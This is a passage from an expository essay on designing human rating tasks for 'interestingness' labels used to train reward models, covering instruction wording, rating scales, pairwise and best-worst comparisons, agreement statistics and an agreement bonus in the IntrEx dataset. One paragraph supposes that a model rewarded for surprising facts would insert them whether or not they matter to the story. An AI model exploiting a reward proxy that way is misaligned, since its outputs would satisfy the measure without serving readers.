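| Has a stable private taste | Same choice | Same choice | Right |
| Has her own reading of the criterion | Same choice | Same choice | Usually right |
| Copies a chatbot | Usually the same | Usually the same | Right |
| Picks the worse response on purpose | Same choice | Same choice | Wrong |
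| Is careful but has no preference on this pair | Often changes | Often changes | Right |
| Always clicks on the left | Same choice | Changes | Wrong half the time |
| Clicks at random | Changes half the time | Changes half the time | Wrong half the time |

The first three raters are almost indistinguishable, even with all three checks. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters to find out how they interpret the criterion. A developer could look for copying by running the same pairs through popular chatbots and checking whether any rater matches one chatbot far more often than other raters do. A match would only justify suspicion, because a person can honestly make the same choices as a chatbot.

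## How instructions change the labels

Developers write clearer instructions to keep raters from misreading a criterion, but first they have to decide whether they want the rater's own view at all.

### Asking for a view or setting a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels on subjective questions. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own view, so two raters can disagree and both be right. Under prescriptive instructions, raters apply a definition that someone else has written, so if they disagree, either somebody misapplied the definition or the definition is incomplete.

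A descriptive question might be "Did this reply interest you?" A prescriptive version might tell raters to answer "yes" if the reply contains a relevant fact that most adults don't know. If a reply explained Olbers' paradox, an astronomer who teaches it every year could answer "no" to the descriptive question and "yes" to the prescriptive one.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the choice of instructions matters. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

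| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal, but the prescriptive question with a short definition did not raise it at all. The control group also disagreed about mostly the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members relied on their own views.

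This result is about hate speech, but it also raises a doubt about LaMDA's labels. Google's raters had a short definition of "interesting" and no example of an interesting response, so they were in roughly the same position as the control group. The instructions look prescriptive and even include a rule for unsure raters, yet many of the labels may record personal taste. Röttger and colleagues warn against this kind of dataset, which is neither a proper survey of people's views nor a consistent application of one view.

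*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) gives a real example of descriptive wording. Raters choose the more helpful of two chatbot responses, where "helpful" means "whatever answer you personally find more useful". But the instructions also include a few rules about faults to watch for, such as a response that promises to do the task and then doesn't do it. A developer could turn this into a descriptive question about interest by replacing "useful" with "interesting", and could keep the list of faults.

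A descriptive question, which asks raters for their own views, makes disagreement between them legitimate, but it can't make each rater's opinion stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions avoided suggesting that more personalised answers were better. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this gap could be chance. Participants judged which answer they preferred overall, not which was more interesting.

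Prescriptive projects often discard cases on which labelers still disagree after following the guidelines. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models know when to apply a user's stored preferences, had three people label each case by a written guideline and kept only the unanimous cases. It dropped, for example, cases where an unusual layout might seem readable to one person and too informal to another. This makes the test cleaner, but a dataset of interest ratings built the same way would lose most of the cases on which tastes differ.

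### Rewording the question

Sometimes raters disagree because they don't understand what the developer wants. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) first asked 18 crowd workers how specific each of 40 replies was to its context, and kappa was 0.12. The researchers suspected that the term and their explanation were too hard to follow, so in a second survey they asked "How common is the response?", with a clearer description and more intuitive examples. They called this criterion informativeness, and kappa rose to 0.31.

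The new question may well have been easier, but it was also a different one, and neither version measured interest. Suppose someone asks what to do tonight and the chatbot replies that its uncle breeds llamas. The reply is uncommon, but it isn't specific to the conversation. A rater would score it much like a bland reply such as "I don't know" on the first question, but would give the two replies very different scores on the second. The researchers changed both the examples and the wording, so it is unclear which change helped. They eventually dropped informativeness and asked only about overall quality, where kappa was 0.63.

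In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) tested questions about interest. Raters read two conversations and chose between the highlighted speakers. The researchers piloted 13 questions on four criteria and, for each criterion, kept the wording with the highest agreement, measured as the share of raters who gave the most common answer. The last column converts this share into the chance that two raters would agree.

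| Wording | Most common answer | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker is interesting and one is boring: which is more interesting? (paraphrased) | 86.7% | 77% |
| "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" | 81.5% | 70% |
| "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% | 59% |
| "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% | 58% |

The pilot is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each question received only about 20 answers, so the gap between the best and worst wordings is three or four people, which could easily be chance. Because the scores are noisy, picking the wording with the highest score also tends to overstate how good it is.

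All the answers about interest also concerned a single pair of conversations. The researchers picked a pair in which a human speaker should clearly beat a weak chatbot that tended to repeat itself. A wording that helps raters reject a repetitive chatbot may not help them choose between two good speakers. Li and colleagues caution that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters understood the question as intended.

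Later chatbot research at Facebook, where Li and colleagues worked, nevertheless reused questions that had produced the most agreement in the pilot. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) measured engagingness with "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and kept the exact wording, citing the earlier search for agreement. But a person might choose a kind, patient partner for a long conversation and a more exciting one for five minutes.

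Telling raters what to ignore can also raise agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three people judged whether each response to a prompt with an image was correct. In pilot rounds, some raters objected to debatable details, such as whether liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. The revised instructions told raters to focus on major errors and omissions, and the share of unanimous judgements rose from 61% to 75%. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so average agreement between pairs of raters rose from 74% to 83%. Practice between rounds may have contributed.

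This narrowing seems harmless for ratings of correctness, since nobody can settle what the liquid was and the developer doesn't need to know. But people rating interest would have little left to judge if they ignored everything about a story that reasonable people dispute.

### Paraphrases

Rewording instructions can change the labels even when the meaning is supposed to stay the same. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, to generate four paraphrases of each rating instruction. People checked that the paraphrases kept the intended meaning, and the researchers then gave all the versions to human raters and to language models acting as raters. Ten freelancers labeled 650 items, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 across tasks. This figure may not be comparable with an ordinary kappa because the researchers normalized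 their coefficients to run from 0 to 1. They also cite earlier experiments in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa among people by about 0.1.

The language models reacted much more strongly. When a model answered a yes-or-no question about whether a response was interesting, its answers under the five wordings had an average kappa of 0.39, with a range of 0.15 to 0.55 across the five models. Repeating a fixed prompt gave about 0.89, so most of the instability came from the wording. This matters to any developer who replaces human raters with a model and writes only one prompt.

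However, no wording was clearly the best. On three datasets that also had human ratings, though not specifically of how interesting something was, answers to the original prompt correlated with those ratings at 0.42 to 0.49, and the best paraphrase raised the correlation by at most 0.02. Averaging a model's answers over the five wordings raised it to about 0.54. Some of that gain may come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording, but it suggests that a developer needn't rely on one phrasing.

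### Training raters and arranging the task

A developer can go further and teach raters how to form their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple delivery game in which a vehicle gains or loses points as it moves across a grid. Raters compared two short paths. One rule is to prefer the path that collects more points, and another is to prefer the path whose moves come closer to the best ones available. The first rule may favour a path on which the vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, while the second may not.

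The researchers taught each rule to ten people. Both groups' choices fitted the rule they had learned significantly better than untrained raters' choices did. Compared with the untrained raters' labels, labels from people trained on the decision-quality rule led to better learned scores, but labels from people trained to count points led to worse ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse scores to a technical difficulty in recovering the true scores from preferences of that kind.

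The researchers also tried changing only the question, with nine raters per version. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make raters consider where each path left the vehicle. This significantly moved choices towards judging the quality of the decisions rather than counting points.

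These experiments used small groups and did not involve text or judgments of interest. But the researchers knew the true value of every move, so they could check whether raters who followed instructions more closely produced a better result. A developer collecting labels of interest has no true values to check against.

Raters' beliefs about the system can affect their labels, as can the question they are asked. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that people's beliefs about a self-driving car's capabilities significantly affected which of two simulated driving videos they preferred. Raters of stories might likewise be more generous if they read in the instructions that a small model wrote the stories.

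The order of the questions can shift labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each person to one of five arrangements of the task.

| Arrangement | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
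|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

When raters went through the whole batch twice, they applied each label less often in the second pass. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one explanation for lower-quality labels in that pass.

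The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each arrangement. When the models judged new tweets for hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between any two of them was 0.75 to 0.84. The arrangement probably caused only part of this disagreement. Each arrangement had different raters, and no two groups had an identical task, so there was no way to measure how much the models would have differed anyway.

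Kern and colleagues note that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts, though this evidence doesn't measure interest. LaMDA's raters always judged interest last, after sensibleness and specificity. Judging it first might have changed the share of responses rated interesting, even apart from the rule that let earlier answers decide later ones.

### When agreement comes from a narrower question

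When raters agree, a developer can tell that they are answering the same question, but not whether that question is still about interest. Validity means that a label measures what it is supposed to measure, and a developer can lose it while raising agreement.

In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) wrote a fairly tight definition of interest for rating chatbot replies, because some people find football interesting and others don't. A dull, generic reply scored 1. A reply that could engage the reader, for instance with an opinion, scored 2. A reply scored 3 if it was "very interesting or presents an interesting fact". Mehri and Eskenazi call the definition somewhat rigid.

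In their examples, a remark that *Space Jam* is the highest-grossing basketball film gets the top score. "i love tom brady . i love tom brady ." gets a 2, presumably because it is an opinion, though few readers would find the repeated sentence even somewhat interesting. The definition also uses the word it is meant to define, so raters still have to decide which facts are interesting.

The tight definition of interest did not produce especially high agreement. The raters were six dialogue researchers who had done a trial round and discussed the results. Their scores for interest correlated at 0.58 on one set of conversations and 0.43 on another, compared with 0.72 and 0.66 for overall quality, which had looser instructions. This doesn't show that tight definitions reduce agreement, because the two criteria used different scales and raters judged overall quality after considering everything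 else. Another group would have had to rate interest without the definition to show what effect it had.

If a developer defines "interesting" as "contains a surprising fact", raters will agree more, because they mostly have to look for a fact and decide whether it is surprising. But they could then accept a reply noting that the town hall has 412 windows and reject a gripping account of a night in a lifeboat.

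Whether the labels get better or worse depends on how closely surprising facts track interest and on how many raters the developer can afford. Suppose the aim is to predict how interesting readers find a response on average. Leaving aside systematic errors that raters share, the correlation between a label and that average is

correlation = link × √reliability

Here, "link" is the correlation between what the question measures and readers' average interest, and "reliability" is the correlation between two sets of labels from different raters. For a question that asks about the rater's own interest, we assume a link of 1 and a correlation of 0.30 between individual raters. For the tight definition, we assume a correlation of 0.80 between individual raters.

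| Question | Link | One rater per response | Average of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's own interest | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Surprising fact, closely tied to interest | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Surprising fact, loosely tied to interest | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

With one rater per response, the tight definition predicts average interest better than the open question if the link is above √(0.30 / 0.80), or 0.61. With five raters, the link must be above 0.85. Extra raters help the open question a lot, but however many raters judge whether a response contains a surprising fact, their labels can't predict average interest better than the link allows. The numbers are invented, but this limit applies to any tight definition with a link below 1.

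There is evidence that questions about facts are poor substitutes for questions that call for judgement. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether an object violates a rule based on those facts. Using the factual labels to train models to judge rule violations introduced a notable error. The study covered only rule-breaking, but "contains a surprising fact" and "is interesting" differ in a similar way.

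Tight definitions still have advantages. Anyone can read the definition and object to it, whereas the standard behind a descriptive label is known only to the rater. Röttger and colleagues point out that developers can also use disagreement to find careless raters and gaps in the guidelines. And sometimes a developer wants the narrower quality. The maker of a trivia app, for example, may care only about surprising facts.

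Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that no set of instructions can fully define a subjective concept without losing touch with how people use it. They cite a study of television violence whose researchers concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on concepts that people understand but can't define precisely, though they also want clear procedures and practice rounds.

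I think the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of a label. A tight definition is sound when the developer wants the defined property, but risky when the label stands in for readers' interest, because the labelling process won't reveal how the two differ.

One compromise is to keep a broad definition but have raters record which part of it they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this for prescriptive labelling generally, because developers otherwise can't tell which guideline led to each label. For interest, a rater could mark a reply as surprising, witty or insightful. If surprise predicted readers' interest poorly, the developer could give it less weight without collecting new labels. Raters' stated reasons would also need checking, because Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made.

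### Checking a definition against readers' choices

To check whether a tight definition of "interesting" still matches what readers find interesting, a developer needs evidence from people who have never seen the definition. One test would start with several hundred pairs of stories, labeled once under the tight definition and once with an open question. New readers would then see the openings of both stories in a pair and choose one to finish. Later they might choose which writer's next story to read, or which story to pass on to a friend.

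Suppose the tight labels favour the story that readers choose in 55% of 400 pairs, and the open labels in 65%, each with a margin of error of about five points. The open labels would then seem the better measure of interest, even if their raters agreed less. If the tight labels predicted choices equally well, the developer could use them and save money. None of the chatbot wording experiments described above included a test like this.

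When labels come from behaviour, they depend on which behaviour is measured. With Berlyne's patterns, viewing time and which pattern people chose to look at again would have produced opposite labels. People also keep reading because they are angry or confused. A developer should therefore record more than one kind of behaviour and ask some readers directly whether the story interested them.

The labels should also predict something that general quality doesn't. Readers usually prefer a fluent story to a garbled one, so labels based on a definition of interest could predict that preference just by tracking fluency. Comparing stories that other raters consider equally well written would remove most of that advantage. It would also help to examine the wrong predictions, especially stories that readers loved but that didn't meet the definition, because these show what it leaves out.

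A developer who uses the labels to train a model would have to repeat the test with new readers on the trained model's own stories. Surprising facts may go along with interest in ordinary writing because good writers choose facts that matter to the story. A model rewarded for surprising facts can add them whether or not they matter to the story. Mehri and Eskenazi saw something similar with people. On one set of conversations, replies written specially for their study scored 2.90 out of 3 for interest, while the original human replies scored 2.64. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that the new writers had the rating task in mind.

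## Scales, comparisons and reference examples

After deciding what to ask raters, a developer must choose the form of the answer. Raters can score each response, pick the better of two, or judge a response against an example. The same opinions can produce different labels depending on the form.

### Same order, different scores

Suppose Ben and Clara score four texts for interest on a five-point scale.

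| Text | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| A bank robbery | 5 | 4 |
| A night in a lighthouse | 4 | 3 |
| A cousin's wedding | 3 | 2 |
| A bus timetable | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two raters put four texts in the same order but never give the same text the same score. By chance they would match on 19% of texts, so their Cohen's kappa is −0.23. If they compared the texts two at a time instead, they would agree on all six pairs and their kappa would be 1.

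The comparisons remove the difference in strictness between raters, but they don't record how strong each preference is. Clara's choices would not show that both the wedding and the timetable bored her.

The wording of a comparison can make it harder to tell whether raters found either option interesting. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, told raters to suppose that one chatbot response was interesting and the other boring, and then asked which was more interesting. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, let raters comparing conversations for engagingness answer "neither" only if they couldn't tell which was the better fit. Raters would therefore answer "neither" for two equally gripping conversations and also for two equally tedious ones.

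Raters can differ in strictness even when the only choices are "yes" and "no". For *Are Some Tweets More Interesting Than Others?* (2013), Alonso, Marshall and Najork asked experienced crowd workers whether randomly chosen tweets were interesting. One worker said "yes" to 1% of 1,850 tweets and another to 32% of 450. If those two had judged the same tweets at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 31% of them, even if they ranked every tweet identically.

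A developer can correct for strictness afterwards by subtracting each rater's average score from their ratings. This works if every rater sees a similar mix of responses, but it also hides whether a rater gave low scores because they were strict or because they were bored.

Raters also use a scale differently from one day to the next. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale. The same people rated 180 of the terms twice. Their second score differed from the first 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more frequent when more time had passed between ratings. The task did not involve interest, and most people would find it easier than judging a story. Some raters also favour one part of a scale, such as the middle, and subtracting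 a rater's average score won't fully correct that.

### Are comparisons more reliable?

Researchers often say that raters agree more when they compare items than when they score them. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) both make this claim, and the second says this is because comparing is a simpler task. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) explains why it might be simpler. To score responses consistently, a rater has to remember what a 3 meant an hour ago, while a comparison requires only the two items on the screen. Two researchers in that study compared 400 pairs of conversations by asking which system they would be more likely to talk to again, and their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83. This doesn't test the claim, because a fair test would have the same people score the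 same items as well.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared two ways of rating general quality, using 720 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, each scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, compared the same responses in pairs. Two raters judged each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

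| Measure of agreement between two raters | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, using the size of the score or preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same choice of A, B or no preference | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for that choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |

For the last two rows, Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each rater's two scores into a choice by checking which was higher. Scores had the higher value on one kappa and comparisons on the other, but both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence that comparison data were of higher quality. One likely reason is that comparing two scores from the same rater removes the effect of that rater's strictness, as a direct comparison does.

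Asking raters to compare items instead of scoring them changed the labels on individual pairs. A rater's choice in the comparison task matched the choice implied by her own scores only 60% of the time, though in most mismatches one of the two choices was "no preference". The tasks also differed in which items raters disagreed about most. The lists of items with the widest disagreements in each task overlapped by 0.25, on a scale where identical lists would score 1 and unrelated lists roughly 0.11.

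Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the two tasks may measure different things. That may be right, but nobody repeated a task in the same form, so some raters might have changed their answers even if the task had stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated the same comparisons after three days favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. With just two raters per item, the list of disputed items would also change a good deal between sessions.

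*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a larger effect from a smaller change. Raters scored responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or two side by side. The two kinds of score implied inconsistent orders for 58% of 500 pairs. Some of these cases are probably ties in one setting and slight preferences in the other, and some must come from raters' ordinary inconsistency. The paper suggests that raters attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. If so, raters comparing how interesting two responses are could give more weight to the most visible difference between them, such as a joke in one, than to something both do well. This result also concerns general quality rather than interest.

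Smith and colleagues asked raters how interesting chatbots were, which they preferred overall, and how human they seemed. They compared how easily five methods could tell two chatbots apart, including yes-or-no labels on each response, a score from 1 to 5 for a whole conversation, and comparisons of single responses or of whole conversations. No method was best in every case. Comparing single responses worked well when the chatbots had learned from different data and one often answered less appropriately. Comparing whole conversations worked better when the difference emerged only over several turns. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well when the chatbots were similar but differed slightly in quality, as with two sizes of the same model. These results don't establish which method gives more consistent labels, because a method can distinguish chatbots well on average even if individual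 raters often disagree.

Finch and colleagues also tested scores against comparisons, but preferred a third method. Their raters marked whether each response showed particular behaviours, such as contradicting itself or following up on what the user had said. Being interesting is not one of the 16 behaviours, so using this method to measure how interesting a response is carries the same risk as a tight definition.

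The clearest recent evidence for comparisons comes from language models acting as judges. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models assessed six candidate replies to each of 300 situations. When they scored the replies separately, they agreed on which of two was better 74.6% of the time. When they compared each reply with one written by a person, they agreed 87.7% of the time. Comparative judgements also matched the majority of human rankings more often, at 73% against 63% to 69% for separate scores. Agreement rose more than accuracy, so some of the extra agreement came from the models making the same mistakes.

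That study compared every candidate reply for a situation with the same human reply. For labels of interest, a shared reference could show when neither option interested the rater much, which ordinary comparisons hide. If both Clara's wedding and her timetable lost to a moderately interesting reference story, the developer would know that neither had impressed her.

### Best–worst scaling

A rater can also judge several items at once. In best–worst scaling, she sees four items and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that these two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs. If she picks A as the most interesting and D as the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

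Each item appears in several sets of four, and its score is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

If a story is shown eight times and raters choose it as best five times and as worst once, its score is (5 − 1) / 8, or 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, so they give some indication of how far apart two stories are, which a single comparison does not. But the scores are relative to the set, so the least dull story in a dull set will score close to 1.

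Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases, collecting the same total number of answers for each method. To measure reliability, they randomly split the answers into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the nine-point scale. The advantage was greatest on difficult items, such as positive phrases containing a negative word ("nothing wrong", for example), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17.

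They also report that best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers per term, while the rating scale needed ten. However, each best–worst answer covers four terms, so raters read each term 12 times under best–worst scaling and 10 times under the rating scale. This hardly matters for single words, but reading is most of the work of judging stories, so the advantage would probably disappear. The rater would also have to keep four stories in mind. The experiment measured the sentiment of words, so it gives only indirect support for using the method to measure interest.

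### Rescaling scores from written explanations

Another approach keeps the scores and tries to correct them afterwards. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) addresses cases where two raters have the same opinion of a response but score it differently. Each rater gives a score and explains it in writing. A language model then uses both to assign a new score, following the same rubric for every rater. If Ben gives a story 4 and Clara gives it 2, but both write that the opening gripped them and the ending dragged, the model can give them the same new score.

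The method was tested on answers to questions about documents, which raters judged for completeness. The new scores were closer to those that experts gave using the rubric, but agreement between raters barely changed, going from 0.33 to 0.32. If most of the disagreement had come from raters using the scale differently, a common scale should have increased agreement. Apparently, either raters disagreed about the answers themselves or their explanations weren't detailed enough to reveal a shared opinion.

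Explanations of interest ratings could show whether a rater is strict or bored, which subtracting the rater's average can't do. They could also mislead, as Wu's experiment on choice blindness showed. The rubric also brings back the problem of defining interest, because somebody has to decide how many points a gripping opening is worth.

### IntrEx: interest rated beside a dull rewrite

The IntrEx dataset combines a rating scale with reference examples. Tan and colleagues had three second-language learners score each part of an English lesson from 0 to 4 for interestingness and for expected interestingness (how interesting they thought the next part would be).

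Tan and colleagues ran a pilot in which raters scored single messages. They describe the agreement between raters as relatively low, without giving a figure, and the work as tiring. They then made several changes.

- They showed each message beside a "boring" version. A language model had rewritten the message, keeping the main information but removing colourful language and extra context. A teacher's remark that ended "hold on a sec" became a request to wait momentarily while the teacher processed the information.
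- They added extracts from two reference conversations, on which earlier raters had largely agreed, to the beginning and end of each task. This gave everyone some of the same material to calibrate their scores.
- In a later round, they asked for one score for a whole sequence of messages, such as the part of a lesson devoted to homework. Scores had often stayed the same from one message to the next within a topic, so rating each message added work but little information.

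They also removed work in which someone gave the same score to ten or more messages in a row. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, was higher for sequences than for single messages.

| | Single messages | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AC2 for interestingness | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| AC2 for expected interestingness | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| AC2 for both together | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Average interestingness score | 2.10 | 1.35 |
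| Items rated | 7,118 | 5,801 |
| Raters | 96 | 48 |
| Whose messages they rated | Teacher's or student's | Teacher's |
| Model that wrote the boring versions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
| Pay | £7 an hour | £8 an hour, plus a possible £3 bonus |

The difference in agreement is too large to be chance, but its cause can't be determined from the study. Both rounds included boring versions, though written by different models, so including them can't explain the difference. Rating whole sequences may well have helped, because a long passage gives raters more to judge and one odd message matters less. But the raters, the pay and the mix of messages changed at the same time. Only the pilot could show whether the rewrites raised agreement, and no agreement figure has been published for it.

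The rewrites may also have changed what people rated. The two versions contain the same information and differ mainly in style, so a rater who sees them side by side may reward the original for being chatty and pay less attention to whether the grammar point is interesting. Each message also has its own rewrite, so raters don't compare every message with the same reference, as they would with one fixed story.

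#### How much agreement is 0.39?

An AC2 of 0.39 sounds like modest agreement, but random numbers come close. Tan and colleagues had a program draw scores from a bell curve centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and it agreed with the average human scores for single messages at 0.35. By the standard formula, two such programs would agree with each other at 0.39. (The formula printed in the paper would give random guessers about zero, but the published 0.35 fits the standard one.)

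This happens because AC2's estimate of chance agreement is low and near misses get most of the credit. On a scale from 0 to 4, neighbouring scores get 0.75 of full credit. Raters who mostly choose middling scores will be close to each other whatever they read. The human raters may not have guessed, but their AC2 alone can't rule it out.

Scores that predict something would be better evidence. Tan and colleagues trained two small language models on the sequence labels, and both agreed with the average scores for single messages at an AC2 of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o. This suggests that the two groups of raters responded to some of the same features. But the results lack an obvious baseline, a program that always answers 2, which could get a misleadingly high AC2.

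#### Paying raters to agree

The bonus makes the sequence figures harder to interpret. If the three people in a group reached an AC2 of at least 0.5 on interestingness, each received £3 and priority for future tasks. This rewards careful reading if careful readers tend to agree, but it also rewards correctly guessing how the other two will rate.

Suppose the lesson spends ten minutes on the history of irregular verbs, which fascinates one rater. Her honest score is 4, but she suspects that most people would give 1, so an honest answer could cost her and two strangers £3 each. If she answers 1, agreement rises, but the label no longer records her interest. Groups with varied tastes have the most to gain from answering this way, so the bonus removes personal taste from the labels where tastes vary most.

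Raters can even earn the bonus without reading anything. Imagine three people who each toss a coin for every sequence and answer 1 or 2. Any two of them give the same answer half the time, for a credit of 1, and neighbouring answers the other half, for a credit of 0.75, so their average credit is 0.875. With these weights, AC2 sets the credit expected by chance at

0.75 × (1 − 0.5² − 0.5²) = 0.375

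Their AC2 is therefore

(0.875 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.80

That is well above the threshold, and they would seldom give ten identical answers in a row, so the check for repeated scores would rarely catch them. Each of them only needs to suppose that low scores are common, so they don't need to communicate. The average score of 1.35 suggests that low scores were common.

The bonus may explain only part of the rise in agreement between the two rounds. Raters earned it only for agreeing on interestingness, where agreement rose by 0.18, but agreement on expected interestingness rose too, by 0.13. However, raters who had learned to give safe answers to one question could easily have done the same on the other. Offering the bonus to a random half of the groups would have separated its effect from that of rating whole sequences.

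### Using agreement to examine the question

Alonso and colleagues used agreement between workers to diagnose problems with their labeling task, not as a target. They wanted to train a program to find tweets that would interest a broad audience, and they collected about 250,000 labels on more than 50,000 tweets. They first asked workers to sort tweets into categories such as news, jokes spreading online, and "thinking out loud". The three workers who labeled each tweet all chose the same category for only 13% of tweets, so the researchers switched to asking whether each tweet was interesting. Workers found "yes" or "no" answers easiest. When a later version offered four labels and asked for reasons, more workers left tasks unfinished or answered carelessly.

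Agreement on the yes-or-no question was still poor. For 1,870 random tweets with five answers each, Alonso and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.037, no better than chance. But by their own table of votes, alpha should be 0.19 (1 − 0.169 / 0.209), because two workers who judged the same tweet differed 16.9% of the time, where chance would predict 20.9%. A majority called 113 tweets interesting, about four times as many as chance would produce if all the workers said "yes" equally often. The workers therefore seem to have had a weak shared taste in tweets.

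The researchers then checked whether careless workers were to blame. A companion paper, *A Human-Centered Framework for Ensuring Reliability on Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2013), describes seven small experiments, each with 100 news tweets and five workers per tweet. Before judging whether a tweet was interesting, workers counted its hashtags, which a program could verify, and said whether it contained a person's name, which takes a little thought but has a right answer. The table gives the range of Krippendorff's alpha across the seven experiments.

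| Question | All workers | Workers who passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| How many hashtags? | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| Does it name a person? | 0.72 to 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Is it interesting? | 0.03 to 0.19 | −0.04 to 0.15 |

Removing workers who made more than a few mistakes on the checks did not raise agreement about how interesting the tweets were in any of the seven experiments. The same people, rating the same tweets, agreed well about names but hardly at all about interest. Low agreement on interest therefore can't be due to workers who weren't reading. The checks are worse at catching someone who counts the hashtags correctly and then picks any answer to the harder question.

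Finally, the researchers split interest into six labels to find out which parts of it people shared. Workers could apply more than one label to a tweet, unless the labels contradicted each other.

| Label | Alpha, news tweets | Alpha, random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Trivial | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Funny | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Provokes curiosity | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Useful information | 0.08 | 0.01 |
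| Important news | 0.31 | 0.00 |

When workers judged each quality separately, agreement improved only for "worthless" and "important news", and only on news tweets. Some of the other figures are based on very few labels. For example, workers called news tweets funny just ten times. But if the ambiguity of "interesting" were the main problem, agreement should have risen much more. The limited improvement points towards differences in taste or knowledge, at least for tweets.

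A developer could use these results to treat each label differently. Workers agree enough on "important news" for a majority vote to be meaningful, if the tweets come from news organisations. "Provokes curiosity" is closer to what most people mean by interesting, but a majority vote on it would mostly depend on which five workers rated the tweet.

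## What a reward model learns from inconsistent labels

Careless ratings and sincere minority opinions look the same in the training data, but careless ratings mostly shrink the differences between scores, while conflicting tastes can change which response scores highest. If most raters share a preference, such as for confident prose, the reward model scores responses as if that preference were part of the criterion.

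### Random errors

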